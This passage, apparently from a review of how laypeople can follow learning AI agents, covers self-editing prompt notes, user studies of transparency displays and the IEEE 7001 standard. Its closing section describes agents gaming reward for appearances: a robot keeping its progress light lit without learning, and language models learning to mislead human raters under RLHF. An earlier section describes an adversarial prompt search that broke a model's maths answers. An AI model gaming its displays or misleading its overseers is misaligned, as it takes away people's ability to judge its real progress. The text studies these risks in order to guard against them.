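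Even a single rule can be hard to read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a job-scheduling program in which one rule multiplies five quantities by different weights, adds the results and checks whether the total is above zero. A layperson would struggle to say which quantities decided the outcome, even though an engineer can trace the calculation.

Ai and colleagues tested whether a learned strategy can be too complex to help people. Participants practised simple games, including one with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different appearance. Some learned from examples alone, while others also saw explanations based on rules learned by MIPlain. Short rules that were easy to apply improved people's play, but people given overly complex rules played worse than those given no explanation.

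The researchers propose two limits. People must be able to search the possible strategies of the kind they are learning, and applying a strategy must take less effort than working out the move unaided. The number of possible strategies grows quickly with the number of rules. With four rule templates, three concepts and two conditions per rule, their formula gives 4 × 3³ = 108 strategies for one rule, 11,664 for two and about 1.26 million for three.

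A good concept can make a rule easier to apply. For example, a player who counts pairs doesn't have to think several moves ahead. Similarly, "along the north wall" replaces a list of separate squares in the cleaning robot's rules. The experiments measured how well people played, so they don't show how many rules an observer can follow while an agent is still changing them.

Readable rules work best for agents with a few inputs that people can name. If the policy becomes too large for people to read, the display can show only the rules that have changed or that apply to the current situation. A language model can turn these into plain sentences, but it may introduce errors. *Scheduling That Speaks* suggests automatically checking that each explanation mentions only concepts found in the program and gives the correct direction for every effect.

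## Agents that write down what they learn in plain language

A system built on a language model can learn by editing a text that the model reads before each task, such as instructions, notes on past mistakes or a list of lessons. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training normally adjusts, stay the same. An observer can read each new version of the text as it appears. The model also reads the text while deciding what to do, whereas a trained agent doesn't receive the rules that people extract from it.

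### One round of learning

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the idea that uses two language models. One, the learner, makes predictions from its current instructions. The other, the optimizer, reads those instructions, the predictions and the correct answers, then writes new instructions and explains the change.

In one run, the learner had to predict one number from another, and the hidden rule was y = 3x² + x + 2 plus random noise. Its first instructions only described the task, so it guessed. After ten examples, the optimizer wrote that the two numbers seemed to rise together and proposed a straight line, which made the predictions worse. After ten more, it wrote that a line was too simple and switched to a formula with x². The third update adjusted that formula until it fitted closely. An ordinary error curve would have shown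 the error rising and then falling, but not why. In another run, the optimizer kept the straight line to the end, so readable updates can show that a learner is stuck on a wrong idea without correcting it.

Later methods also test each edit before keeping it. A full round then has five steps:

1. The agent attempts a few tasks with the current text.
2. A program scores the attempts and, where possible, adds details such as an error message.
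3. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback, and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong.
4. The model edits the text to address the diagnosis.
5. The agent tries again with the new text, and the system keeps the edit only if the score improves.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses all five steps but keeps several versions of the text at once. A version stays in use if it gets the best score on at least one task, even if its average is low. The next edit may start from any of these versions, so the history branches like a family tree. Someone reading the versions in the order they were written might see a lesson disappear and return. Readers can follow the history more easily if they see only the current version's ancestors, with a short label for each change, as Agrawal and colleagues show for one of their tasks.

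Two other methods keep most of the text stable. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the text is a list of items, each with a count of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. New lessons become new items, which an ordinary program merges into the list. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single document and by default allows at most four additions, deletions or replacements per round. It keeps the edited document only if that version scores higher on a separate set of tasks. With either method, an observer who has read one version needs to read only the changes.

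### A cleaning robot's note in three versions

Suppose a language model steers the cleaning robot and receives a description of the objects around it. The rewards are still 0.5 for each patch of dirt, 1 for the exit and −1 for a broken vase.

| Version | The note | The next run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean both patches of dirt, then go to the exit. | Cleans both patches but breaks the vase by the door | 1 |
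| 2 | Clean both patches of dirt, then go to the exit. Keep one square away from furniture and vases. | Breaks nothing but leaves the patch by the sofa dirty | 1.5 |
| 3 | Clean both patches of dirt, then go to the exit. Keep one square away from vases. Passing close to furniture is safe. | Cleans both patches and breaks nothing | 2 |

The second version shows the owner that the robot learned something from the accident, even though the run looked like a failure. It also shows that the lesson is too broad. An owner who knows there is dirt beside the sofa can predict that the robot will miss that patch, and can correct the note before the next run. The third version shows that the robot has dropped the rule about furniture but kept the one about vases. Without the note, an owner who saw the robot drive close to the sofa might have concluded that it had forgotten the accident.

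The note also changes faster than a table of Q-values. The Q-learning robot may have to learn about one vase sixteen times, while a sentence written after one accident covers every vase. This breadth is risky because the claim that furniture is safe, which is based on one run beside one sofa, would also cover a wobbly lamp stand. A display could attach the evidence to each sentence, for example "based on one run beside the sofa".

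The second version would have passed the retest, because the score rose from 1 to 1.5. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) calls this a core weakness of agents that edit their own memory, because an edit can improve the score while recording an unsafe shortcut or an overly broad rule. *Hippo* (2026) adds that an agent can reach a correct result through flawed reasoning and so learn a wrong lesson. Teachers should therefore read new lessons after successes as well as failures.

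### How editing text compares with training the weights

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights, and with MIPROv2, an earlier method that improves a prompt by choosing instructions and worked examples. They used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six sets of tasks, including answering questions from several documents, checking claims, protecting private information and solving competition maths problems.

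| Method | Average score, six sets of tasks | Competition maths (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.23 | 27.33 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 20.00 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | 38.00 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 32.00 |

GEPA did better than weight training on all six sets except competition maths. It needed about 3,900 attempts on average, compared with 24,000 for weight training. The weight training in this table adjusted only a small add-on to the model, but a comparison with training all the weights gave a similar result.

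The other two methods also improved on fixed prompts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email, an agent's average score rose from 42.4 to 46.4 with GEPA and to 59.4 with the itemised list of Zhang and colleagues. But their method depends on good feedback. When the system had no correct answers to learn from, accuracy on one financial task fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent because misleading lessons had entered the list. With SkillOpt, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six sets of tasks rose from 58.8 to 82.3, compared with about 74 with instructions written by human experts.

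*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), a replication of GEPA and SkillOpt on two newer models, found less consistent gains. GEPA raised accuracy on maths problems from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent with one model and from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent with the other. Neither method improved answers to questions that draw on several documents. In one case, SkillOpt accepted an edit that raised the retest score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on fresh questions fell by 3.2 points.

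An edit can pass the retest by luck, especially if the system tries many edits on the same tasks and keeps the best. Giummarra and colleagues estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce:

gain from luck ≈ (σ / √n) × √(2 × ln k)

Here n is the number of tasks in the retest, k is the number of edits tried, and σ measures how much the change in score varies from task to task. In one of their SkillOpt runs, n was 100, k was 20 and σ was 0.323, so luck could account for about 7.9 points. The system accepted an edit that gained 0.8 points, and the score on fresh questions fell by 6.2 points. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the edits as independent. A lay observer who sees a new sentence in the notes will assume the agent has learned something useful, so the display should mark the sentence as provisional until it has helped on fresh tasks.

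### Text that grows too long or too technical

Yang and colleagues' finished documents are short, at 379 to 1,995 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the longest is about 1,500 words. Each took one to four accepted updates to produce. Yang and colleagues argue that someone who works in the field could read and check such a document in minutes. But a single update could add a lot of text for an observer to absorb at once. One expanded a document from 145 to 883 tokens.

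Short text can also be hard to understand. One rule for a simulated household robot begins "Keep a horizon-aware visited/frontier ledger", which roughly means the robot should track where it has searched, where it hasn't and how many steps it has left. Technical terms sometimes accompany better performance. Xiao and colleagues trained a model to recognise pneumonia in X-rays, once with a sentence stating this purpose and once without. The version with the sentence was more accurate, and its instructions came to include terms such as "pneumatocele formation". Most patients could not check these instructions, although a doctor could.

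The text may also become more complicated than the task requires. When Xiao and colleagues' learner had to separate two groups of points, the first update produced a perfect rule, which was to check whether x is above or below zero. The optimizer kept revising the rule, and by the end of training it had become a very deep decision tree.

Shortening the notes can harm the agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues argue that people often benefit from concise generalisations, while language models do better with long, detailed text. In their example, a system rewrote all its notes at every step. One rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent that the agent achieved without notes. A designer should therefore leave the agent's notes intact, give the observer a separate summary, and check that summary for accuracy.

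Some notes are too long for people to read in practice. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), the learned text ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, and the longest would take more than four hours to read at a normal pace. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that its researchers could not review everything their agents had written, and it calls for interfaces that help people do so. Such an interface could show the owner only the notes that have changed since yesterday, or those the agent used in its last task. Pruning the notes may also help the agent, since *Hippo* reports that agents that keep adding notes without consolidating them can perform worse than agents with no memory.

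### When editing a note doesn't have the expected effect

An owner who changes "Keep one square away from vases" to "Keep two squares away" expects the robot to leave a wider gap. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on their notes in this way. They studied four systems on nine sets of tasks. Three of the systems gave the agent both full records of earlier attempts and short lessons drawn from experience, and the fourth gave it only lessons. The researchers altered this material before the agent read it:

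- They removed the content but left the heading.
- They shuffled the steps in a record, or distorted important parts of a lesson.
- They substituted material about something unrelated.
- They replaced a lesson with meaningless symbols.

Altering the full records usually made the agents much less successful, while altering the lessons often made little difference. The system that relied on lessons alone became less successful at web tasks when the researchers removed them, but distorted lessons, irrelevant lessons and even strings of symbols worked about as well as the real ones. The presence of some text seems to have helped more than its meaning. Larger models performed better overall but showed the same pattern.

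Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations: many lessons are too vague to guide an action, the models give more weight to the task in front of them than to stored advice, and on factual questions a model may already have the information it needs. When lessons did affect behaviour, they sometimes made it worse. On some tasks that the agent had completed without lessons, adding them distracted it, made it expect a page layout that wasn't there, or led it to skip a check.

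These tests mostly compare success rates, which may miss some effects. A robot that obeys the new rule about vases might take a different route and still earn the same score. An owner learns more from measuring the behaviour that the note describes, in this case the robot's distance from the vase.

Text that looks harmless can have a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse, to search for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail without contradicting its instructions. The text they found included facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76 to 10 per cent, mainly because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from its formatting instructions instead of an answer. Ordinary notes are unlikely to do so much damage, since this text came from a deliberate search. But *SkillLift* (2026) notes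 that changing a few words in an agent's instructions can turn a successful run into a crash. The results of these experiments often contradict what most readers would expect, which is that distorted advice matters and trivia about honey does not.

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a mistaken rule shapes an agent's actions, the agent stores a record of them, and a later round of learning draws the same rule from the record. If a robot's owner deletes a rule about keeping away from furniture, the robot may write it again after reviewing ten old runs in which it avoided the sofa. The owner's correction should therefore stay in the notes with the reason for it, or the system should mark the old runs as bad examples.

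A designer can check a note by running the agent with and without it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) does this at several checkpoints, removing the learned document from the prompt while leaving the saved copy unchanged. The same method works for a single sentence. If the robot keeps its distance from the vase in 19 of 20 runs with the sentence and 18 of 20 without it, the sentence has little effect on that behaviour. Reversing the sentence's meaning is a stricter test, but it is best done in simulation if the robot could damage something valuable.

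### What the text leaves out

The robot's note leaves out what a vase is and how to plan a route around one, because the model's weights supply that knowledge. The weights also supply habits that aren't in any note. An owner who finds nothing about pets in the notes can't tell whether the robot already avoids cats or has never dealt with one. The weights also affect how well an agent can use its notes. With the same prompts, Qwen3 8B averaged 54.85 on GEPA's six sets of tasks, while GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model, averaged 62.03. The robot's behaviour can therefore change if the manufacturer replaces its model, even if the notes stay the same.

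The gap widens if training also changes the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model's weights and its prompts. They argue that editing text usually can't match the gains from training weights, which conflicts with most of GEPA's results but fits its result on competition maths. To separate the two effects, they tested every combination of old and new weights and prompts. On a difficult set of claims to check, accuracy was 10.6 per cent with only the new prompts, 11.6 per cent with only the new weights and 21.2 per cent with both. In maths, nearly all of the improvement came from the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent, so someone following the prompts would have seen almost none of what the model had learned.

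The same four-way test would be useful for any agent that learns in both ways, because with it the display can show how much of the latest improvement is due to the notes.

### Describing what changed in the weights

Weights can also change without producing any text. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edits them itself and gets better at problems it has never seen without needing a new prompt, so the whole improvement is in the weights. In *Keel* (2026), a stronger model edits the weights of another model that handles images and text. The stronger model writes an explanation with every action, over sessions lasting 7.6 to 11.8 hours. An observer can read these explanations much like a laboratory diary, but the reason given for an edit is not evidence of its effect.

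To describe what a training run changed, a designer can compare the model's behaviour before and after:

1. Give the same prompts to a checkpoint from before the run and one from after it.
2. Have a language model read the pairs of answers and summarise the differences in plain language, for example "The later version gives shorter answers and asks more questions."
3. Collect new pairs and hide which checkpoint wrote which answer.
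4. Ask a reader who has only the summary to pick the later answer in each pair.

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so if the reader is right 85 per cent of the time, the summary describes a real and common difference. It may still omit rare differences. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why these matter: changing the weights can bring out behaviour that was extremely unlikely before. If the trained model does something new in one answer out of 1,000, a sample of 200 answers will miss it about 82 per cent of the time. The designer therefore also needs prompts aimed at the behaviour that would do the most harm. The model's written reasoning might offer further clues, although training can distort it.

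Language models can also summarise what training data reward. Preference data consist of pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and training makes the model being trained more likely to give answers like the marked ones. One language model can read part of the data and propose rules such as "People preferred answers that admitted uncertainty." A second model then tests the rules by using only them to predict people's choices in the rest of the data.

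The accuracy of these predictions needs a baseline. If the rules predict 72 per cent of the choices, but always picking the longer answer predicts 70 per cent, the rules add very little, and "People preferred longer answers" would be a fairer summary. Even accurate rules may name the wrong cause, since answers that admit uncertainty may also be longer. The designer can test this by editing answers so that only one property changes and asking people to choose again. Because a model may learn something other than the preferences in the data, the summary of the data should appear beside the comparison of checkpoints.

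None of the results above, for notes or for weights, come from testing whether laypeople can follow the text. Zhang and colleagues describe their lists as interpretable for users, but their experiments involved no human subjects. Yang and colleagues support their claim of readability with document lengths, numbers of edits and sample rules. The checks on summaries have the same weakness if the reader is another language model, which may correctly interpret a phrase that would confuse a layperson. Using laypeople as the readers in the fourth step of the comparison would test whether the summary is accurate and understandable.

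## Testing whether laypeople can follow

To find out whether a display works, a designer can ask people what they think the agent knows and will do, then compare their answers with a record of the training. Suppose the cleaning robot has the display proposed earlier, a light labelled "learning now" and a gauge of how well the robot does its task. A test could run as follows:

1. Recruit people who resemble the robot's eventual owners. Record their age, whether they can program and whether they have used a robot before. Tell them only what an owner would be likely to know.
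2. Assign them at random to two groups. Both groups watch the same recordings for the same length of time, but only one sees the display.
3. Use the training log to choose at least three moments: one when the robot's estimates are changing fast but its reward has not yet risen, one when its reward is rising, and one after the reward has levelled off. Add a recording of a robot whose learning is switched off.
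4. Ask both groups the same questions at each moment. Choose one question in advance as the main measure.
5. Decide in advance how many people to test, and which result would justify keeping the display.

Without the recording of a robot that isn't learning, a participant could answer "it's still learning" every time and almost always be right. A third group could watch a light that flashes at random. If this group did as well as the group with the real light, the light would be helping only by making people watch more closely.

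The last two steps guard against false positives. With five independent measures and the usual threshold of 0.05, a useless display has a 23 per cent chance of producing a significant result on at least one of them. If a designer checks a single measure after each of five batches of participants and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance of wrongly concluding that a useless display works is about 14 per cent.

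The questions can also teach people about the robot. Lee, Simmons and Admoni use this effect deliberately in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their system shows people examples of a robot's behaviour, asks them to predict its route in a new situation, and keeps testing and correcting them until they get it right. In an evaluation, both groups therefore need the same number of questions, with either the same feedback or no feedback.

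### What to measure

| Measure | How to score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Share of actions the observer names correctly in advance | Common sense is enough in easy situations |
| Estimating progress | Improvement the observer reports, compared with measured improvement between two checkpoints | The checkpoints must be far enough apart to differ measurably |
| Mental model discrepancy | Observer's estimate of ability minus measured ability | Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out |
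| Knowing when to stop teaching | Rounds taught after the agent was ready, or still needed when the teacher stopped | People also stop because they are tired or annoyed |
| Quality of teaching | What the agent can do alone after a fixed amount of teaching | The agent may improve even if the teacher understands nothing |
| Self-reported understanding or trust | Ratings on a scale | People can be confident and wrong |

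Laypeople's predictions should be judged against the best achievable accuracy. The cleaning robot makes one move in ten at random, so even someone who knew its whole table could predict only about 93 per cent of its moves. Early in training, many moves are tied, so "no preference" has to be an option.

Lee and colleagues also measure how bad a wrong prediction is by its regret, the reward a robot would lose by taking the predicted route instead of its best one. Their delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 point for each move. If going around the mud takes four extra moves, the robot drives through it. Predicting that detour gives a regret of 4 − 3 = 1, and predicting a detour of ten extra moves gives a regret of 10 − 3 = 7. People taught with the repeated tests had 43 per cent less regret than those taught by a baseline method.

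Mental model discrepancy requires the observer's estimate and the agent's ability to be on the same scale. The designer can ask, "In how many of its next ten runs will the robot clean both patches and break nothing?" Suppose an observer answers eight, which is a rating of 0.8. The designer then runs the saved checkpoint many times with learning switched off, and it succeeds in half of the runs:

discrepancy = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

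The observer overestimates the robot by 30 percentage points and might leave it alone with the vases too soon. A second observer who answers two has a discrepancy of −0.3. The two discrepancies average to zero although both observers are badly wrong, so a designer should also average the sizes of the errors. More test runs give a more precise estimate of the robot's ability. Five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true ability from about 0.24 to 0.76, while 50 in 100 narrow the range to 0.4–0.6.

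Testing an observer only once can be misleading when the agent is still learning. If the robot's ability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 over three checkpoints, an observer who answers 0.8 every time is off by 0.6, 0.3 and 0. A designer who tested only at the end would conclude that this observer understood the robot perfectly, even though the observer had noticed no change.

To measure whether teachers know when to stop training, the designer has to let them decide. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had two groups of machine-learning novices, 24 and 30 people, guide agents through a maze in Minecraft. The teachers could stop because they were satisfied or because they were frustrated. A designer should ask teachers why they stopped, since one who gives up at the right moment may not have recognised that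 the agent is ready.

### A live display for people who had never seen the robot

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested an on-screen display of a robot's plan on people who received no explanation of the display. The small tracked robot searched a pen for humans. Its plan had six priorities, including avoiding obstacles, checking whether a warm object was a person, and sleeping to save its battery. The display highlighted whichever part of the plan was active.

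In one experiment, people watched a video of the robot online, and in the other, adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched it in person. Everyone described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the answers without knowing who had seen the display.

| | Video, no display | Video, display | In person, no display | In person, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
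| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of their answers, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display made people's answers significantly more accurate in both experiments (p = 0.0065 and 0.0013), but it significantly increased their belief that they understood the robot only in the in-person experiment. As with Richter and colleagues' teachers, asking the online viewers only whether they understood would have hidden the benefit. The display might even have seemed unnecessary, because viewers without it averaged less than 2 points out of 6, yet 68 per cent of them said they understood.

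Even with the display, people scored little more than half marks. Some participants with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was making a three-dimensional map or looking for particular colours. The in-person comparison is also less reliable than a randomised one, because the researchers switched the screen on and off at intervals over three days instead of assigning visitors at random. The visitors without the display were on average eight years older than those with it.

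Because the robot followed a fixed plan and did not learn, the experiments show that untrained people can read a live display of a robot's priorities, but not that they can follow priorities that change. The written questions also needed testing. Most online viewers misunderstood "Why does the robot stop every so often?", which was meant to refer to sleeping. Wortham and colleagues excluded the question and added "when all its lights go out" to it for the second experiment.

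A screen isn't always practical. In a follow-up, *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak about its choices instead. Early results showed a significant improvement in understanding, similar to the visual display's.

### Four versions of an explanation

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared two kinds of explanation, separately and together. The first kind, reward bars, splits each Q-value into the parts that come from different rewards:

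Q-value of an action = sum of its Q-values for each type of reward

The same could be done for the cleaning robot. Suppose it is near a vase, and its table contains these values:

| Move | Exit | Dirt | Vases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | +0.50 | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| North | +0.40 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.65 |

The robot goes north. The bars show its owner that the exit alone would have favoured going east, but the vase and the dirt changed the choice. This would address the belief that the robot has ranked its subgoals and become stuck on one.

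The second kind of explanation, a saliency map, highlights the parts of the scene that most affect the agent's estimates. Anderson and colleagues calculated it by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each estimate changed.

Researchers recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and one saw only the game. Before each attack, participants predicted which object the agent would choose. Any explanation appeared only after the attack, so participants could not use it to find the answer. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions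 against a list of correct concepts.

Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also described it significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

When people made predictions, by contrast, no group did best throughout, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. At four decision points, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could help little. At the points where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than guessing. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Those with both had a lot of information to work through, and they ran out of time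 on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

A person can describe an agent's aims well and still fail to predict its next action. A teacher deciding whether to intervene needs to predict the agent's actions, while a user choosing which tasks to give it may benefit more from understanding its aims. The designer should choose a main measure that fits what the person has to decide, and include test situations in which the obvious guess is wrong.

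Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, also noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. These predictions were left over from training. The agent had learned with SARSA, an algorithm whose estimates account for the agent's own exploratory moves. It had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its estimates still reflected those attacks after the random moves had stopped. Participants saw the agent only after it had finished training over 30,000 games, so the study can't show whether people would have spotted the problem as it developed.

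### Teaching a robot arm with and without a display

At the end of their review, Habibian and colleagues report an experiment with a robot that did learn during the test. Twelve people taught a robot arm to fit legs onto a chair by physically correcting its movements. The arm had some initial training, but not enough to finish the task.

To estimate its own uncertainty, the arm trained several neural networks on the same corrections, each from a different random starting point. If the networks largely agreed on where to move next, the arm counted as confident. If they disagreed by more than a set amount, it counted as unsure. Each participant taught the arm in three conditions:

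- They saw only its movements.
- A monitor also showed a sphere at the next place the arm would reach for, green if the arm was confident and red if it was unsure.
- An augmented-reality headset showed the places in the room itself, and a wristband squeezed the teacher's wrist when the arm was unsure.

When people saw only the arm's movements, they misread which chair leg it was working on 35 per cent of the time, and so corrected the wrong part of the task. They never made this mistake with the monitor or with the headset and wristband. The arm also placed the legs more accurately after teaching with the monitor than after teaching from the movements alone, and most accurately after teaching with the headset and wristband. All of these differences in accuracy were significant.

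Participants liked the monitor best, partly because the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. A designer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the monitor, even though the headset led to a more accurate robot. Participants also trusted the arm significantly more with the monitor than without a display, but the increase with the headset was not significant.

People only had to read the display to get their perfect score for recognising the chair leg, because both displays marked where the arm was going. This was enough to improve their teaching, but to test what they had understood, researchers would have to ask them where the arm would go if someone rearranged the legs.

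Trust ratings are especially hard to interpret because more trust is not always better. One survey statement was that the participant "could trust the robot to do the task correctly". Agreement is a good result only if the robot can do the task. Winfield and colleagues point to evidence that explanations can make people over-confident in a system. Instead of asking for a trust rating, a designer can ask people which tasks they would leave the robot to do alone and compare their choices with its success rate on each. Ratings are still useful for learning whether a display is tiring or unpleasant, as the complaints about the headset show.

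### How many people a test needs

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect the designer wants to detect. Researchers usually express this size as d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect. If people's errors in judging the robot's ability have a standard deviation of 0.2, a medium effect would reduce the average error by 0.1, for example from 0.3 to 0.2.

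For two separate groups, a rough formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-tailed threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With d = 0.5:

2 × 2.8² / 0.25 = 62.7

A more exact calculation gives 64 people per group, or 128 in total. If one in ten might drop out, the designer should recruit about 143. Asking each person ten questions makes that person's score more precise, but the sample size is still 128, not 1,280.

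With only 20 people per group, a study would detect a medium effect about one time in three, so the many null results from small groups are weak evidence about whether a display works. Larger effects can be detected with fewer people. The published figures imply a d of about 0.9 for Wortham and colleagues' display, which would take roughly 20 people per group to detect, and about 0.46 for Anderson and colleagues' reward bars. Planning for the larger figure would be risky, because small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

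About 34 people may be enough if each person tries both versions and the effect is 0.5 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores. But people who have seen the display can't forget what they learned from it about the agent, so two separate groups are usually safer.

### Common faults in the existing tests

Many participants in these studies are young, educated and used to technology. Habibian and colleagues' 12 participants came from a university community and had an average age of 25, and eight had interacted with a robot before. Half of the students in Anderson and colleagues' study were engineers, and 78 per cent had played similar games for at least ten hours. Some comparisons also involve very few people. In the pilot by Chao and colleagues, two of the three groups had two members each.

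Participants often know more about the agent than an ordinary observer would. Anderson and colleagues gave participants a 20-minute tutorial on the displays, and Hilpert and colleagues checked that people had understood the introduction before they watched a robot learn. This preparation is reasonable if owners will receive it too. Otherwise, the designer should also test a group without it.

In several studies, including those by Huang and colleagues, everyone met the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Habibian and colleagues avoided this problem by having four people start with each of their three conditions. Srivastava and colleagues used a Latin square, in which each version appears equally often in each position. In their first study, people gave less advice to most of the agents they met later, perhaps because they were tired or had lost interest.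 Without the Latin square, this decline could have looked like a difference between the agents.

The tasks are also much simpler than those people will give real agents. Anderson and colleagues built their own game because commercial strategy games offer too many possible actions for a controlled study, and they warn that their results might not hold in a complex game. An observer who can follow an agent's choice among four objects may not be able to follow a household robot's choice among hundreds of options.

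Many tests use agents that have stopped learning, which is the most serious gap for this subject. Anderson and colleagues used a trained agent, Lee and colleagues a finished policy, and Wortham and colleagues a fixed plan. A finished agent is easier to study because every participant sees the same behaviour. Recordings of saved checkpoints can also be the same for every participant, and they show how the agent changes during training. A smaller live study can then test whether the results hold when people's teaching affects what the agent learns.

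### What the IEEE standard requires

The draft transparency standard described earlier became IEEE 7001-2021, which the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in March 2022. Winfield and colleagues summarise the draft's levels for the users of robots. Each raises a difficulty if the robot is still learning:

| Level | What the robot's maker must provide | Difficulty with a learning robot |
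|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | The manual goes out of date as the policy changes |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of the manual | It has to use the current policy |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The reason may be that the move was random |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The answer may be true only today |

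The draft leaves level 5 undefined for users. Makers can provide a higher level without the lower ones. The levels for the public cover identification as a machine, warnings and data collection. Winfield and colleagues specify a fictional cleaning robot for hospitals. Its users get a manual and an online guide, and bystanders get lights and sounds that show what it is doing. The robot doesn't need to answer users' questions, because it has only a few behaviours. It also doesn't need to log the reasons for its decisions for accident investigators, partly because it will not learn.

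An assessor checks whether each feature is present, not whether it helps laypeople understand the agent. A system can comply by reaching level 1 for just one group, such as accident investigators, although Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed the draft for the European Commission and found it detailed and useful, but wanted more precise definitions of terms such as "appropriate" and "accessible". They also thought it was unclear how to assess the highest levels systematically, such as those that require natural-language explanations.

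The standard's broad scope covers agents that are still learning. IEEE explicitly includes systems that use machine learning and the data used to train them, and Winfield and colleagues argue for assessing systems that learn before or during use, even if this mainly exposes gaps. But none of the draft's levels for users or the public requires a system to show what it has learned so far or how it is changing, and IEEE states that the standard gives no advice on how to design transparency into a system. A designer could fill part of the gap by having people use the "why" and "what if" functions, asking them to predict the robot's behaviour, then repeating the test after further training has changed its policy.

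## Keeping the display truthful when training rewards appearances

A display that passes a test on laypeople can still become misleading later, because the agent keeps learning. The risk is greatest when training rewards the agent for what observers see. A designer does this directly by adding the display to the reward, for example by rewarding the cleaning robot whenever its "learning now" light is bright. People do it indirectly when they reward the agent for a display or explanation they like. Either way, the agent can get more reward by improving its appearance than by improving at its task.

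### Readouts and explanations

Training can distort both readouts and explanations, but in different ways. A readout is a number that the learning algorithm calculates to update itself, such as the TD error behind the Insight signal. An explanation is part of the agent's behaviour, such as a language model's account of why it chose an answer.

The cleaning robot can't falsify its TD error, because the program copies the number straight from the update. It can, however, learn to seek out experiences that keep the number high. Suppose the room has two exits, equally close. One always gives 1 point, and the other gives 2 points half the time and nothing the rest of the time, so both are worth 1 on average. The designer adds a bonus of 0.5 times the size of the TD error from these ordinary rewards, hoping to encourage learning. At the steady exit, the error shrinks to zero and takes the bonus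 with it. At the random exit, the error stays at about 1:

value of the random exit = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

The robot therefore comes to prefer the random exit, and its light keeps glowing even though the robot has nothing left to learn there. The number stays accurate, but it no longer indicates progress.

Training can distort a language model's explanations more easily than it can distort numbers taken directly from the learning algorithm. The model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, and training makes any wording that brings reward more likely. The explanation can therefore change while the behaviour it describes stays the same. In some displays, a language model turns numbers such as TD errors into sentences. If the model is then trained on people's ratings of those sentences, the numbers stay accurate but the wording can still be distorted.

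### When approval is the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Collecting these judgements is slow, so a second model, the reward model, usually learns to imitate them and supplies the rewards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

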